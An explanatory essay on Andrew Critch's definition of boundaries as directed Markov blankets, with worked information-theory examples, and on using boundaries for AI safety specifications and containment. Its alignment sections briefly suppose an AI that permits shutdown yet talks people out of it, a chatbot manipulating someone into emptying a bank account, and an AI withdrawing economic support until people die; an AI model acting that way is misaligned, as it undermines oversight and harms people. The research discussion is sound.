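# Critch's account of boundaries as directed Markov blankets, and of harm as their violation

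## What does Critch mean by a boundary, and why did he want the concept?

In 2022 Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety, proposed defining the boundary of a living system as a layer that approximately separates the system's inside from its surroundings. One part of the layer carries influence in, and another carries influence out. The definition uses probability theory, so an observer can in principle measure how well a boundary is holding. Critch and others then described many kinds of harm, including harm that AI might do, as influence crossing such a layer against the system's own way of deciding.

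Critch published the proposal as a series of posts on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. On the index page, *«Boundaries» Sequence* (2022), Critch planned to start with a gap in the foundations of game theory, then discuss problems in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. The series would then turn to gaps in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, and finally to existential risk. Part 1, on game theory, appeared on 26 July 2022, and Part 2, on effective altruism, in August. Critch gave the mathematical definition in Part 3a, on 30 October, and applied it to a list of problems in AI alignment in Part 3b, in December.

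Critch (2022) introduces the concept by example in *«Boundaries», Part 1*. A cell membrane separates the inside of a cell from the outside, and skin does the same for a human body. A fence marks off a family's home, a firewall separates a local computer network and its users from the rest of the internet, and a national border separates a state from its neighbours. The list also includes two social groups that have long kept apart with no physical barrier between them. Critch says "living system" rather than "agent" because some of these things have boundaries without behaving much like agents, as when a country's government is divided against itself.

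Critch uses "boundary" to mean a separation that exists in the world, in a way that does not depend entirely on the judgement of the system it surrounds. This rules out arbitrary constraints and mere conventions, though social norms can help maintain a boundary. In a culture where people ask before touching one another, an employee who wants to hug the boss has to get permission, and the norm protects the boss's personal space. Someone who never discusses a romance with colleagues is keeping information from the workplace. In Critch's last example, a man keeps his violent thoughts about a friend to himself. Critch allows that the boundary may enclose the violent part of his mind or may enclose, and protect, everyone else. A cell membrane has no such ambiguity, so Critch is using the word more loosely for social cases. Critch considered calling the series "membranes", the term some later authors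 prefer, but kept "boundaries" for its social overtones.

Critch claimed that most formal descriptions of rational agents leave out that living systems need and maintain boundaries. Jan Kulveit objected in a comment that Critch was ignoring a large academic literature, including the neuroscientist Karl Friston's work and the field of autopoiesis, the study of systems that produce and maintain themselves. Critch accepted the references and narrowed his claim, saying that the idea had not adequately reached economics and game theory, the fields built on utility.

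### Bargaining and a place to walk back to

Game theorists describe each player by a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the player wants more. A set of strategies is an equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only their own. Games usually have many equilibria. Two people who share a kitchen for years might split the cleaning evenly, or one might do four fifths of it. Either arrangement can last if both prefer it to a filthy kitchen and each expects the other to stop cleaning if they do less than their agreed share. Folk theorems show that when players meet repeatedly, or can talk and make commitments, very large sets of outcomes can be stable. The theory is then of little use for predicting what the players will do or for advising them.

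Bargaining theory tries to pick out one outcome from the many. John Nash's solution of 1950 is the best known. It selects the outcome that maximises

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

where u₁ and u₂ are the utilities the two players get from the deal, and d₁ and d₂ are what they get if the talks fail. The pair (d₁, d₂) is the disagreement point. Negotiators know each side's share of it as the "best alternative to negotiated agreement". The rival solution of Kalai and Smorodinsky also depends on a fixed disagreement point.

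In Nash's formula, the split depends on what each side gets if talks fail. Suppose two neighbours can earn 100 dollars by working together, and each values every dollar equally. If both get nothing when talks fail, the formula gives them 50 dollars each. Now suppose the first neighbour threatens, credibly and at no cost to himself, to wreck the second one's shed, worth 40 dollars, unless they reach a deal. The second neighbour's fallback drops to minus 40 dollars, and the formula gives 70 dollars to the first and 30 to the second, even though nobody has touched the shed.

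An agent's preferences alone don't determine the missing point, the "zero" from which to count gains and losses. The standard axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern determine a utility function except for its scale and zero, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures with different scales and zeros.

Critch objects that the theory treats the disagreement point as a constant, when in life it often is not. Nash himself wrote about this limitation in 1953. If one party makes an unacceptable threat during a business meeting, the other may go to the police instead of going home, so behaviour during the talks changes what each side gets if they fail. A walk-away price is meaningful only if the parties have somewhere safe to walk away to. For many people that place is their home, and norms such as minding one's own business and not threatening attack help to keep it safe. In the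 shed example, a good enough fence would restore the even split.

Critch uses this to propose a way of finding the disagreement point, which he offers as a research idea, not a theorem. The first step is to look for a physical boundary strong enough that each party could disengage and manage its own affairs behind it. If there is none, the second is to look for a social convention that protects a boundary. If that fails too, the third is to ask whether the parties would have agreed to respect each other's boundaries before they knew what position each would occupy. Wars fit this scheme because they usually involve the violation of a boundary, or the threat of it, and a struggle over where the new boundaries will be.

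Comments on the post complicate this account. Vladimir Nesov suggested that when a bargain fails, the parties may escalate and bargain again from tighter, less comfortable boundaries, and that this can happen repeatedly. Boundaries would then supply several disagreement points, and one would still have to know which applied. Other commenters discussed the "coco" (cooperative-competitive) solution of Kalai and Kalai, which needs no constant disagreement point. Critch had set it aside because it assumes that players can transfer utility to one another, which seemed to require comparing one person's utility with another's. John Wentworth replied that players can transfer money instead, provided the sums are small enough that utility is roughly linear in them. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that in the games that matter most the sums are not small. If both are right, the gap Critch identified remains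 serious in the conflicts that worried him, though it is modest in everyday deals.

### Boundaries and preferences

By December, Critch (2022) was making the stronger claim, in *«Boundaries», Part 3b*, that boundaries are more fundamental than preferences. For that reason he avoids saying that humans "prefer" that others respect some boundary. His main argument is that an outsider can often detect a boundary by counting how many bits of information the two sides share, whereas preferences are subjective and can be observed only indirectly, through behaviour. Two parties who disagree about nearly everything might still agree on where the boundary lies, which would make it a good thing to write into a contract.

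A reader objected in the comments that preferences are also part of the world and may be entirely visible, as in a program whose source code lets anyone read its preferences. The answer in the same exchange was that preferences are usually hidden, especially in humans, while boundaries are usually evident from outside even when they hide what is inside. Hidden preferences are probably hidden inside a boundary, and the boundary is then easier to verify. This seems right, but it makes the difference one of degree, and boundaries could be easier to see without being more fundamental.

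Critch's second argument does not depend on visibility. In the discussion under Critch's *acausal normalcy* (2023), a reader asked why advanced civilisations would not simply merge their utility functions into one. Critch replied that merging makes the parties vulnerable, so they need to agree on terms. They must decide whether to add their utilities or multiply them, which give different results, and how to guard against a partner that has exaggerated its preferences to exploit the merger. They therefore have to settle how far to open up to each other before any joint utility function exists. This is a good reason to think that boundaries come earlier in the process of reaching agreement, but a weaker reason to think they come first in general, because each party presumably consults its own preferences when it decides which terms to accept.

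### Respect for boundaries as a shared norm

If boundaries are easy for everyone to see, unrelated parties might come to respect them without anyone imposing the rule. Critch conjectured that standard protocols for respecting boundaries tend to emerge in fairly arbitrary colonies of living systems. He called this speculation, but suspected that some version of it could be proved. The mechanism he had in mind is the Schelling point, an option that people converge on without talking because it stands out to all of them. For example, strangers who must meet in a city and cannot call each other may both go to the main station. In *acausal normalcy*, Critch extends the idea to civilisations that can never communicate and can only reason about one another. He argues that a norm about skin or fences has an advantage there because anyone who reflects on it can easily imagine many others doing the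 same.

The published discussion contains no theorem about this, but it does include an informal argument from repeated games. *Respect for Boundaries as non-arbirtrary coordination norms* (2023) starts with an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A seller hopes to get 500 to 800 dollars for a used computer and the buyer is willing to pay 400 to 600, so they might settle at 550. If the buyer is good at reading faces and sees that the seller is already content, the price goes lower. The seller loses money because information leaked out of his head. The post's second example is "angle shooting" in poker, in which a player uses deception to learn how others react, for instance by pretending to match a bet without putting in the full amount. Players who find that this is tolerated at their table should leave for one where it is not. Over time the honest tables attract the players, much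 as groups of cooperators do better than groups of cheats in a repeated prisoner's dilemma (a game in which each side gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats).

The argument depends heavily on the players being free to leave. Someone who can neither leave nor retaliate has nothing to withhold from a cheat. Later commenters on Critch's proposal have pressed this objection. One observed that people's boundaries hold in practice because breaking them provokes a damaging fight, and thought this would mostly stop being true between humans and an AI able to replace them at every job. Another distinguished two meanings of "respect". Parties able to bargain may respect each other's boundaries as a convenient convention and still be ruthless towards anyone too weak to take part. Respect can also mean valuing the autonomy of the weak for its own sake, which a bargain among the strong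 does not guarantee.

Critch does not really dispute this. In *acausal normalcy* he notes that humans already treat each other badly despite such norms, and he strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey them. His third test for a disagreement point, the agreement that parties would have made before knowing their positions, does cover the weak, but that agreement is hypothetical and no one enforces it. So even if the conjecture is true, it would explain only why very different parties could recognise the same boundary. Whether a much stronger party leaves that boundary alone would depend on its values, or on whether somebody could stop it.

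### Three tools from probability

Critch's definition needs three ideas, all of them standard in probability theory.

A Markov chain is a process whose next state depends on its present state but not on earlier ones. In snakes and ladders, for example, where a counter lands next depends on its current square and the roll of the die, not on how it reached that square. Whether a process qualifies depends on how much the "state" includes. If the players in a card game remember earlier rounds, the cards on the table are not enough to predict the next move, but the cards and the players' memories together might be. Critch takes the state to be the entire world at one moment.

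A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, makes the variables inside it statistically independent of those outside. For example, a clerk might work in a windowless, soundproof room and deal with the world only through an in-tray and an out-tray. Events in the street may be related to what is on the clerk's desk, since a strike in town brings in many complaints. But someone who has the complete record of both trays can't guess what is on the desk any better by also learning what happened in the street. The trays are therefore a Markov blanket. If the clerk can hear the crowd through the wall, they are only an approximate one.

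Conditional mutual information measures how approximate. It is the number of bits that one variable tells you about another when you already know a third:

I(X; Y | Z) = Σ p(x, y, z) log₂ [ p(x, y | z) / ( p(x | z) p(y | z) ) ]

The fraction compares how often x and y occur together, given z, with how often they would if they were unrelated given z. When they are unrelated given z, the fraction is 1, so its logarithm and the sum are both 0.

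Suppose it rains on half of all days, and two colleagues carry umbrellas exactly when it rains. Seeing whether one has an umbrella gives you one bit of information about whether the other does. If you already know the weather, it gives you no new information, so the conditional mutual information is zero. Now suppose that on dry days the two phone each other in the morning and toss a coin to decide whether both will bring umbrellas anyway. Once you know the weather, seeing whether one has an umbrella gives you nothing new on wet days and one bit on dry days, for an average of half a bit. That half bit comes from the phone call, a channel between the two people that the weather does not account for. For the clerk, the same calculation, given the record of the trays, yields zero when the room is soundproof and a positive number when noise from the street affects the work on the desk.

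## How does the definition measure whether a boundary is intact?

In *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), Critch uses these tools to define a living system by four properties:

- (a) It is a part of the world.
- (b) It has a boundary, which approximately cuts off direct cause and effect between the system's inside, called its viscera, and everything beyond.
- (c) The state of the boundary splits into an active part, which carries influence out, and a passive part, which carries influence in.
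- (d) The boundary and viscera together make decisions in a way that keeps all four properties going.

The first three lead to two numbers, in bits, that measure how much a boundary leaks. The fourth is deliberately circular and harder to test.

### Splitting the world into four

The state in Critch's Markov chain is the whole world in full detail, not anyone's simplified mental picture of it. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. This function and a starting distribution together determine the probability of every complete history of the world. Critch knowingly leaves out relativity and quantum mechanics, but doubts that this makes the concept useless.

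Each state of the world splits into the viscera V, the active boundary A, the passive boundary P and the environment E. The split is one-to-one, so the four variables together capture the whole state without overlap. They need not be regions of space. Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of agents, argues in *Boundaries vs Frames* that sorting physical objects into inside and outside is too narrow, because a meme or an algorithm has no fixed set of atoms. Garrabrant would instead divide up the set of possible states. Critch agreed with the distinction but wanted "boundary" to cover both kinds of division, since social boundaries are often clumsy to describe in terms of particles.

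Each of the four variables could directly influence any of the four at the next time step, which gives sixteen possible arrows. Critch forbids four: E to V, E to A, V to E and V to P. The environment cannot directly change the system's inside or its actions, and the inside cannot directly change the environment or the system's perceptions. The other twelve arrows are allowed. For example, the environment can affect P, and P can affect V one step later. P can also affect A without passing through V, as in a reflex. A reader of Part 3a noticed that these rules make conversation slow. One person's action affects the other's perceptions, then the other's actions, then the first person's perceptions, so even a reflex reply takes three steps.

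### Infiltration and exfiltration

Real boundaries obey these prohibitions only roughly. Critch measures the shortfall with conditional mutual information:

Infil = Agg over t of I( (V′, A′) ; E | V, A, P )

Exfil = Agg over t of I( (P′, E′) ; V | A, P, E )

A prime marks the next time step. Agg combines the values for all the time steps into one number, for instance by averaging them or taking the largest. Infiltration is how many extra bits the present environment gives you about the system's next inside and actions if you already know its present inside, actions and perceptions. Exfiltration is how many extra bits the system's present inside gives you about the next perceptions and environment if you already know the present actions, perceptions and environment.

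The boundary is perfect when both numbers are zero. When they are small but not zero, Critch calls the boundary an "approximate directed Markov blanket", though he sets no threshold for "small". *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (2025) describes a program that looks for such blankets in simulated data and accepts those that leak no more than a chosen amount. The paper allows some leakage on the grounds that all real boundaries must leak, because otherwise an agent could not learn or cooperate. That claim is too strong by Critch's measures, which don't count what an agent learns through its perceptions as a leak.

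Both formulas compare one moment with the next. The usual Markov blanket condition in the literature on Friston's free energy principle, a theory of how living things persist, compares inside and outside at the same moment. In *Causal blankets*, Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) criticise that condition because it treats inside and outside alike, and so gives no direction of influence. They also object that it rules out memory, because the inside can share no more information with the outside than it shares with the boundary at that moment. Suppose the clerk in the windowless room read last month about a fire across the road and still remembers it. The trays are empty today and the building is still a ruin, so the clerk's memory matches the street in a way that today's trays do not explain. The same-moment condition therefore fails, but infiltration is still zero, because V already includes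 the clerk's memory and so the ruin adds nothing to a forecast of what the clerk will remember tomorrow.

Garrabrant, who had been thinking of the separation as symmetric, credited Part 3a with showing how much the direction of the arrows matters. Some symmetry remains, because swapping V with E and A with P turns each formula into the other. You therefore can't determine from the numbers which side is the organism and which is its surroundings.

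### A room with four bits

The clerk's world can be reduced to four bits: the street E, the in-tray P, the desk V and the out-tray A. E is a fresh toss of a fair coin at every step. The in-tray receives a copy of the street, so P′ = E. The clerk copies the in-tray onto the desk, so V′ = P, and the desk into the out-tray, so A′ = V. But with probability q, the clerk overhears the street through the thin wall and writes that on the desk instead, so V′ = E.

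Since A′ depends only on V, which you already know, any infiltration must show up in V′. If you know P but not E, then V′ differs from P with probability q/2, because the clerk overhears the street with probability q and what comes through the wall differs from the tray half the time. Your uncertainty is H(q/2) bits, where

H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x)

is the uncertainty about a coin that lands heads with probability x. Now suppose you learn E as well. Half the time it matches P, and V′ is certain. The other half, V′ depends on whether the clerk overheard, which leaves H(q) bits. The difference is what E told you:

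infiltration = H(q/2) − H(q)/2

| q, the chance of overhearing | Chance that V′ matches P | Infiltration (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 95% | 0.052 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.311 |
| 1 | 50% | 1 |

Exfiltration is zero throughout, because nothing in the street or the in-tray depends on the desk.

If the wall is soundproof (q = 0), everything on the desk still comes from the street, through the in-tray. Infiltration is zero because it counts only influence that bypasses the in-tray. A forged letter in the in-tray would not count as a leak either.

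Older measures treat this case differently. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014) uses I(S′; E | S), where S is the whole system. If S consists of V, A and P, this equals one bit even with a soundproof wall, because the in-tray's next state, P′, copies the street. The measure is zero only for a system with informational closure, a concept that *Towards designing artificial universes for artificial agents under interaction closure* (2014) credits to Bertschinger and colleagues and explains loosely as being able to describe a system without reference to its environment. Critch's formula leaves P′ off the system's side, so the environment can affect the senses without adding to the measure.

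The answer also depends on the length of a time step. If you look at the soundproof room only at every second step, whatever was in the street at one reading has passed through the in-tray and reached the desk by the next. Infiltration rises from 0 to 1 bit, although the room has not changed. Critch leaves the resolution of time steps to future work. Garrabrant would rather not assume linear time at all when describing boundaries, but accepts that simple notions of time are worth using if they lead to progress.

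The average and the maximum can differ greatly. If the wall vanishes on one scheduled day in a hundred and is perfect otherwise, the average is 0.01 bits and the maximum is 1 bit. But if the clerk has a one in a thousand chance of overhearing at every step, both are about 0.0005 bits, because mutual information already averages over what might happen at each step. Values this low would give little warning about a boundary whose rare failures are fatal.

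### A door that two people open

In the comments on Part 3a, Garrabrant objected mainly to the division of the boundary into A and P. He proposed letting A be the smallest part of the boundary that contains all the information flowing from the viscera, and P the smallest part that contains all the information flowing from the environment. A and P would together cover the boundary but might overlap.

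Critch replied that his definition already allows for mixed cases, since A contains the features that the viscera *primarily* control and P those that the environment primarily controls. He would use Shapley values to assign each fine-grained feature to A or P, so that together they cover the boundary without overlapping. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides a joint result by averaging how much each contributor adds over every order in which the contributors could join. Garrabrant conceded that he had responded to an old draft, but still thought the one-to-one split was unrealistic, because both sides or neither may control some features, depending on how strictly "control" is defined.

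Suppose a door opens only if the clerk unlocks it and a visitor pushes, and each does so half the time, independently. By symmetry their Shapley values are equal, so they don't settle whether the door belongs in A or P. If you put it in A, the visitor's push is a direct influence of E on A. The push determines whether the door opens when the clerk has unlocked it and changes nothing otherwise, so infiltration is half a bit. If you put the door in P, exfiltration is half a bit instead. The definition therefore counts a working door as a leak either way. Garrabrant's overlapping parts describe the door better, but Critch's formulas would then count the half bit twice. Shapley values produce a division except when there are ties, and the false leak is small for features that one side largely controls. But Garrabrant seems to be right about doors, handshakes and conversations, where people most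 often meet at a boundary.

### What the two numbers leave out

Suppose the street's coin is tossed only once, at the start, and never changes. From the second step on, the in-tray always matches the street. Infiltration is then zero even if the clerk constantly overhears the street, because the tray already contains the same information. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012) raise this problem for conditional mutual information in general in *Quantifying causal influences*. If one cause is a copy of another, the measure can be zero however strong the direct influence is. They find it natural to postulate that causal strength is at least as large as the conditional mutual information given the other causes, though they do not insist on this for every reasonable measure. If you accept the postulate, infiltration is a lower bound on the environment's direct influence on the system. A hole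 in the wall can raise infiltration only if the street and the tray sometimes differ, so the result depends on the range of histories one considers.

The number can also overstate how much information has come in from the street. Suppose the desk starts with a random bit, and someone in the street reaches in and flips it whenever E is 1. Infiltration is then 1 bit, but E tells you nothing about what will be on the desk unless you also know the old V. James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015) use an example of this form in *Information Flows?* to argue that such a bit has not flowed from either source, since it exists only in the combination. They conclude that measures built on conditional mutual information do not in general measure flow. For Critch's purpose, this is mostly a problem with the word "infiltration", because anyone who can flip what is on the desk has breached the wall, and the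 number should be positive.

Infiltration and exfiltration also miss chance events that affect both sides at once. If the same fresh random bit enters both V′ and E′ at every step, both measures are zero, although the inside and outside now share a bit that never passed through the boundary. Rosas and colleagues found the same limitation in their own version of a blanket, and note that such a match may be an artefact of sampling too slowly or may mean that the two halves really do evolve as one. The two formulas don't rule this case out, although Critch's arrow diagram does when read in the usual way, with a separate source of chance for each variable. A full check would therefore need a third number, measuring how much information the two sides share at the next step given the whole present state.

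### Decision rules

Property (d) requires a description of what the system does. Critch defines a decision rule as any function r that takes V, A and P and returns probabilities for V′ and A′. The true probabilities may also depend on E, which a decision rule does not take as input. Critch uses "decision" broadly. A rule might update beliefs by Bayes' theorem and choose an action with nearly the highest expected utility or, more realistically in Critch's view, settle for an action that is good enough. "Copy the in-tray" is also a decision rule. A neural network provides a family of rules, one for each setting of its weights.

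The description error measures how badly a rule describes the system's true behaviour. Critch leaves the choice of error function open, provided the error is zero exactly when the rule and the true probabilities agree. A perfect rule implies zero infiltration, because if r gives the right probabilities in every state without using E, then E makes no difference to V′ and A′ once you know V, A and P.

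One of Critch's two examples of an error function is the average Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average number of extra bits of surprise you suffer by forecasting with r instead of the true probabilities. In this case there is an exact relation between error and leakage. Write p(V′, A′ | V, A, P) for the best forecast available without E. If you multiply and divide by this forecast inside the logarithm of the KL divergence, the error splits in two:

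average KL error of r = I( (V′, A′) ; E | V, A, P ) + average KL divergence of r from p(V′, A′ | V, A, P)

The first term is the infiltration at that step, and no choice of rule can change it. The second is never negative and is zero when r is the best forecast, so the smallest achievable error equals the infiltration. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) gives the simpler version without the conditions, in which replacing a true distribution with a guess yields an upper bound on mutual information that is exact when the guess is right.

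In the room with q = 0.5, the best rule gives V′ a 75% probability of matching P and has an error of 0.311 bits. A rule that treats V′ as a fair coin toss has an error of 0.5 bits, of which 0.311 come from the thin wall and 0.189 from the poor rule. "Always copy the in-tray" has an infinite error because it gives zero probability to something that sometimes happens. Critch's other example of an error function, the Wasserstein distance, measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. If the two values of a bit are one unit apart, "always copy the in-tray" has an error of 0.25 by this measure, and no rule does better. So the choice of error function can change which rule counts as the best description of a leaky system.

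A low error does not mean that the system decides well. A moth that flies into every lamp is easy to describe.

Critch also defines a situation rule, which takes A, P and E and returns probabilities for P′ and E′. It describes the surroundings' response without using the system's inside. By the same argument, its smallest average KL error equals the exfiltration.

### Surviving and merely lasting

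Critch next combines the description errors over a stretch of time, again by an average or a maximum, and calls a decision rule a good fit if the result is small. A good fit implies that infiltration stayed fairly low and that the system's own states and actions did little to spoil the rule, which Critch describes as making sufficiently self-preserving choices. If the situation rule fits well, the environment stayed hospitable enough, which Critch suggests as a definition of having a niche. The organism survives as long as the two rules do not damage each other's future too much.

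The condition is circular because the process in (d) has to perpetuate (d) itself. Critch compares it to a fixed point, a value that a function maps to itself. A rule qualifies if it continues to describe a system that follows it. The circularity is not illogical, but a good fit probably doesn't show as much as Critch wants. In the soundproof room, the rule "copy the in-tray" fits perfectly for ever. Yet the out-tray has no effect on the street or the in-tray, so the room has lasted even though nothing the clerk sends out could have helped to preserve it.

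*understanding agency through markov blankets* similarly notes that rocks have reasonably clear boundaries, which last much longer than those of living things. A commenter replied that a hammer destroys the rock's boundary, while a person struck by a hammer is injured but still exists. That difference is real, but it appears only when they are struck. A record of the rock lying undisturbed on a hillside would fit "stay as you are" very well.

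Critch argues for (d) on the grounds that systems which decide to perpetuate themselves tend to last longer, so they are more common among the things we find. This is plausible for a population exposed to many dangers, but it is weak evidence about a single system that has faced few. DeepMind (2022) proposed defining an agent as a system that adapts its behaviour when the effects of its actions on the world change. A test of self-preservation could similarly block or alter the system's actions and measure how the description error changes. If the same rule fits just as well afterwards, the actions were not keeping the system going.

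## When is crossing a boundary a harm, and what would this do for AI safety?

A crossing violates a system's boundary when it overrides the system's decision rule, but other crossings can be welcome. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch imagines two paramecia, single-celled organisms named Alex and Bailey. Alex's decision rule leads it to open up and offer to exchange DNA. If Alex does this without overriding Bailey's rule, and that rule leads Bailey to open up too, then DNA crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it.

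Critch gives no formula for this distinction, and infiltration doesn't capture it. Suppose the gene that Alex passes on comes in two equally likely versions and goes straight into Bailey's viscera. Infiltration is one bit, and it would also be one bit if a researcher had injected the gene with a needle. You could instead count the gene as part of the passive boundary while it passes through the opening. Infiltration is then zero, but so is the infiltration from a virus that the cell takes in by mistake. A commenter on a later post said that viruses generally don't break through a cell's membrane, because the cell lets them in, and asked what distinguishes a virus from food if we can't mention preferences.

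One way to tell whether a crossing is harmful is to look at how the system behaves afterward. A cell that takes in food keeps working as before, while an infected cell starts making viruses. A boundary that leaks more and more can cause a similar change slowly, which can be called "erosion". No decision rule can have an average KL error below the infiltration, so as the leak grows, a rule that once described the system well must eventually stop doing so.

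The test works only if you fit the decision rule to the healthy cell and then check whether it still holds after infection, because some other rule will describe the infected cell perfectly well. But a rule fitted to a two-year-old won't describe the same person at twenty, and growing up isn't a violation, so a loss of fit is at most a warning sign.

### From violation to harm

Chris Lakin, who later organised workshops on boundaries, connected Critch's mathematics to harm. Lakin's *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023) defines boundary violations as infiltration across human Markov blankets. This definition is simpler than Critch's distinction because it drops the decision rule, but it counts every inward leak as a violation, even one the person invited.

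Lakin accepts that people's boundaries leak all the time. Viruses in the air affect people in ways they can't control, and their brain waves spread into the surroundings. But he argues that people work to reduce the leaks. They would take better immunity if it were cheap, and would try to evade anyone who could read their minds. This is plausible, but it is evidence about what people want, which is awkward for a concept that isn't supposed to depend on preferences.

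Lakin's main hypothesis was that most, if not all, active harm from AI can be formally described as a forceful violation of the causal separation between humans and their environment. His examples were murder, which violates a physical boundary, and mind control, which violates an informational one. Two examples are weak support for a claim about most harm, and limiting the claim to active harm excludes neglect. Lakin later removed the passage from the post, explaining that it was no longer necessary and that there were other ways to use boundaries.

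David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known as davidad, gave a more careful definition in January 2024, in the comments on Lakin's *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*. Start with a model of a person in which the outside world acts on them only through the boundary. Compare its prediction error with that of the best model that has the same parts but allows influence to cross anywhere. An action "pierces" the boundary if it makes the gap between the two errors larger than it would otherwise have been. Measured by KL error, the smallest possible gap is the infiltration. But davidad uses a model of ordinary human life, which matters in some of the cases that a reader put to him:

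| Action | Does it pierce the boundary? | davidad's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Distracting someone by speaking | Probably not | Ordinary speech comes through the senses |
| Destroying all of someone's food sources | Almost surely not | Safety needs separate goals for food and water |
| Withholding a cure from a dying person | Definitely not | An omission has no counterfactual impact |
| Encasing an occupied house in concrete | Probably | People can normally walk to nearby streets |
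| Offering a bad trade to someone swayed by an advert | Definitely not | The tendency exploited was already there |
| Showing them the advert | Maybe | It depends on whether the advert works in a normal way |

The concrete doesn't bypass anyone's senses, so a definition based only on infiltration wouldn't count it as a violation. davidad counts it because it makes a normal person's movements impossible. Adding more concrete around someone who is already imprisoned doesn't count, because it makes no further difference. Starving someone by destroying their food doesn't count either, so on davidad's definition a deliberate act can kill a person without violating their boundary.

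### Uses in AI alignment

Critch had already suggested several uses for boundaries in Part 3b, without relying on a formal definition of harm.

Corrigibility means that an AI system cooperates when its makers try to correct it. For Critch, this requires the AI to open its boundary so that people can shut it down, stop an action or rewrite its code. It must also respect the human boundary by not interfering too much with people's thinking about whether to correct it. The first requirement mostly restates the problem, because it doesn't specify when the AI should open its boundary or to whom. The second is useful because it rules out an AI that allows people to shut it down but talks them all out of doing so.

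Critch treats changes to human preferences as the counterpart of corrigibility, with people rather than AI systems opening up to outside influence. Bayes' theorem is a rule for updating beliefs, but there is no comparable rule for preferences. The cells of an embryo build a body by opening and closing channels to their neighbours, so he hopes that embryology might suggest one, though this is still only an analogy.

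Containment means confining an AI to a "box" with restricted output channels. Some people have argued that a well-aligned AI would need no box, or would stay inside because people preferred it to. Critch advises defining the box by information flow, so that checking it doesn't depend on the AI's understanding of anyone's preferences. Such a check would find a hidden channel, but it wouldn't show whether a message sent through a permitted one is dangerous.

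Critch also proposes "scoped consequentialism", in which an agent has a goal and a scope, meaning the parts of the world that it may consider and use in pursuing the goal. In his example, letting an electrician in to repair your wiring doesn't permit them to visit secretly and unplug your heater, even if this would prevent an electrical fault, or to rig your thermostat to send emails to your mother from your account. The scope restricts how the electrician works and even what they think about, so Critch believes it would be a mistake to combine it with the goal in a single objective. Small crossings can be fine, as when the electrician overhears your phone call and makes a joke. You can tell from information flow that the electrician reached your email, but you need to know what the two of you agreed to judge whether this was out of bounds.

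An AI should also know when it has done enough. Critch suggests that "enough" usually means enough to keep some living system going, such as enough food for a person, and that "too much" often means violating a boundary, as in moving money out of a company's account without permission. Here too, whether an act counts as a violation depends partly on permission.

### A minimal safety specification

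davidad wanted to use boundaries as a specification that a computer could check. His Open Agency Architecture, published in December 2022, would keep superintelligent AI in a box and use it to produce plans for limited tasks. People would carry out a plan only after verifying, against a formal model of the world, that it met certain safety criteria. The AI would not need to care about humans for this to work.

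The plan needs criteria that are short enough to write down and strong enough to prevent a catastrophe. Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* quotes davidad's "deontic sufficiency hypothesis" that such criteria exist in the form of a set of features that humans can understand, and that keeping them all near zero is feasible and would make existential safety highly probable. He was optimistic largely because of Critch's and Garrabrant's work on boundaries. His favourite goal was to "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings", which he thought much less ambitious than encoding human values.

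A rule against violating boundaries would cover violence and pandemics, because an attacker or a pathogen comes from outside. It would not cover cancer, which arises inside the boundary, and an AI treating cancer would conflict with the rule. The rule's effect also depends on whether the AI must respect boundaries or defend them. An AI that only respects boundaries won't release a pathogen, but it may let a natural one spread. To stop a pandemic, it has to defend people, which requires deciding whose boundaries to cross.

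In a dialogue with Lakin, *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), davidad agreed that boundaries would not be sufficient for safety and that one would also have to specify things like clean air and water. His ultimate aim was to formalise rules against doing harm, disrespecting autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding humans from cooperation. The hypothesis therefore depends heavily on the list of things to be specified besides boundaries. Lakin hoped this list would be "tractably small", but leaving something off it could be as deadly as the destroyed food.

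### Where violation and harm come apart

One commenter on Lakin's 2024 post predicted that every definition of a boundary would fail in one of two ways. A narrow boundary would leave easy ways to torture or destroy someone without crossing it. If boundaries were wide enough to prevent this, they would overlap and people would cross them constantly, so only "implied consent" would separate harmful crossings from harmless ones. Another participant replied, correctly, that nobody had shown this for every possible definition, but the particular cases mostly support the prediction.

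Manipulation is the most serious case for AI. A chatbot that talks someone into emptying their bank account influences them only through their eyes and ears, so infiltration is zero. Critch and Lakin both want to count tampering with people's minds as a violation, but the formula misses tampering done with words. As a commenter told Lakin, it doesn't help much to know that an attacker can get in only through the channels you left open.

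davidad called persuasion a weak point of the concept. He would count "superstimuli" that exceed the senses' normal operating range, but noted that existing advertising is already pretty bad. One of his remedies is to forbid autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with humans at all. Human-level AI supervisors in a sandbox would reject any proposed action that they could interpret as a meaningful message. This might suit a boxed system that designs a power grid, though people would still have to read its plans. It can't work for an assistant whose job is to talk. His other remedy, a test for deception, requires a model of what people believe, which brings back much of the psychology that boundaries were meant to avoid.

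Surgery is the opposite case, because it crosses a boundary deeply but helps the patient. In *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis*, a critic uses it to argue that no simple rule about boundaries can be right. Lakin replies that there is no conflict if the patient has consented, though he adds that consent does not always cancel a violation. davidad saw that his own definition couldn't handle surgery, since an overzealous protector would stop the scalpel. He thought the answer was "boundary protocols", rules by which a person can authorise a crossing. He attributed the idea to Critch but did not see how to work out the mathematics. Consent seems to resolve the problem for most operations, but not when a patient arrives unconscious. Relying on it also makes manipulation more dangerous, because someone who can talk you into consenting can then cross your boundary with permission.

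An AI can also cause harm by withdrawing support that people depend on. The same critic imagines an AI that automates the whole economy, waits until people can no longer run it themselves, and then ends all maintenance. Everyone dies, even though the AI has crossed no boundary. Lakin answers that if the AI had promised its support, people would have planned around the promise, so breaking it would be a kind of theft. His answer extends the boundary to include promises, and it fails if people came to depend on the AI without any promise. davidad's separate goals for food and water are a better answer, at least for the necessities they cover.

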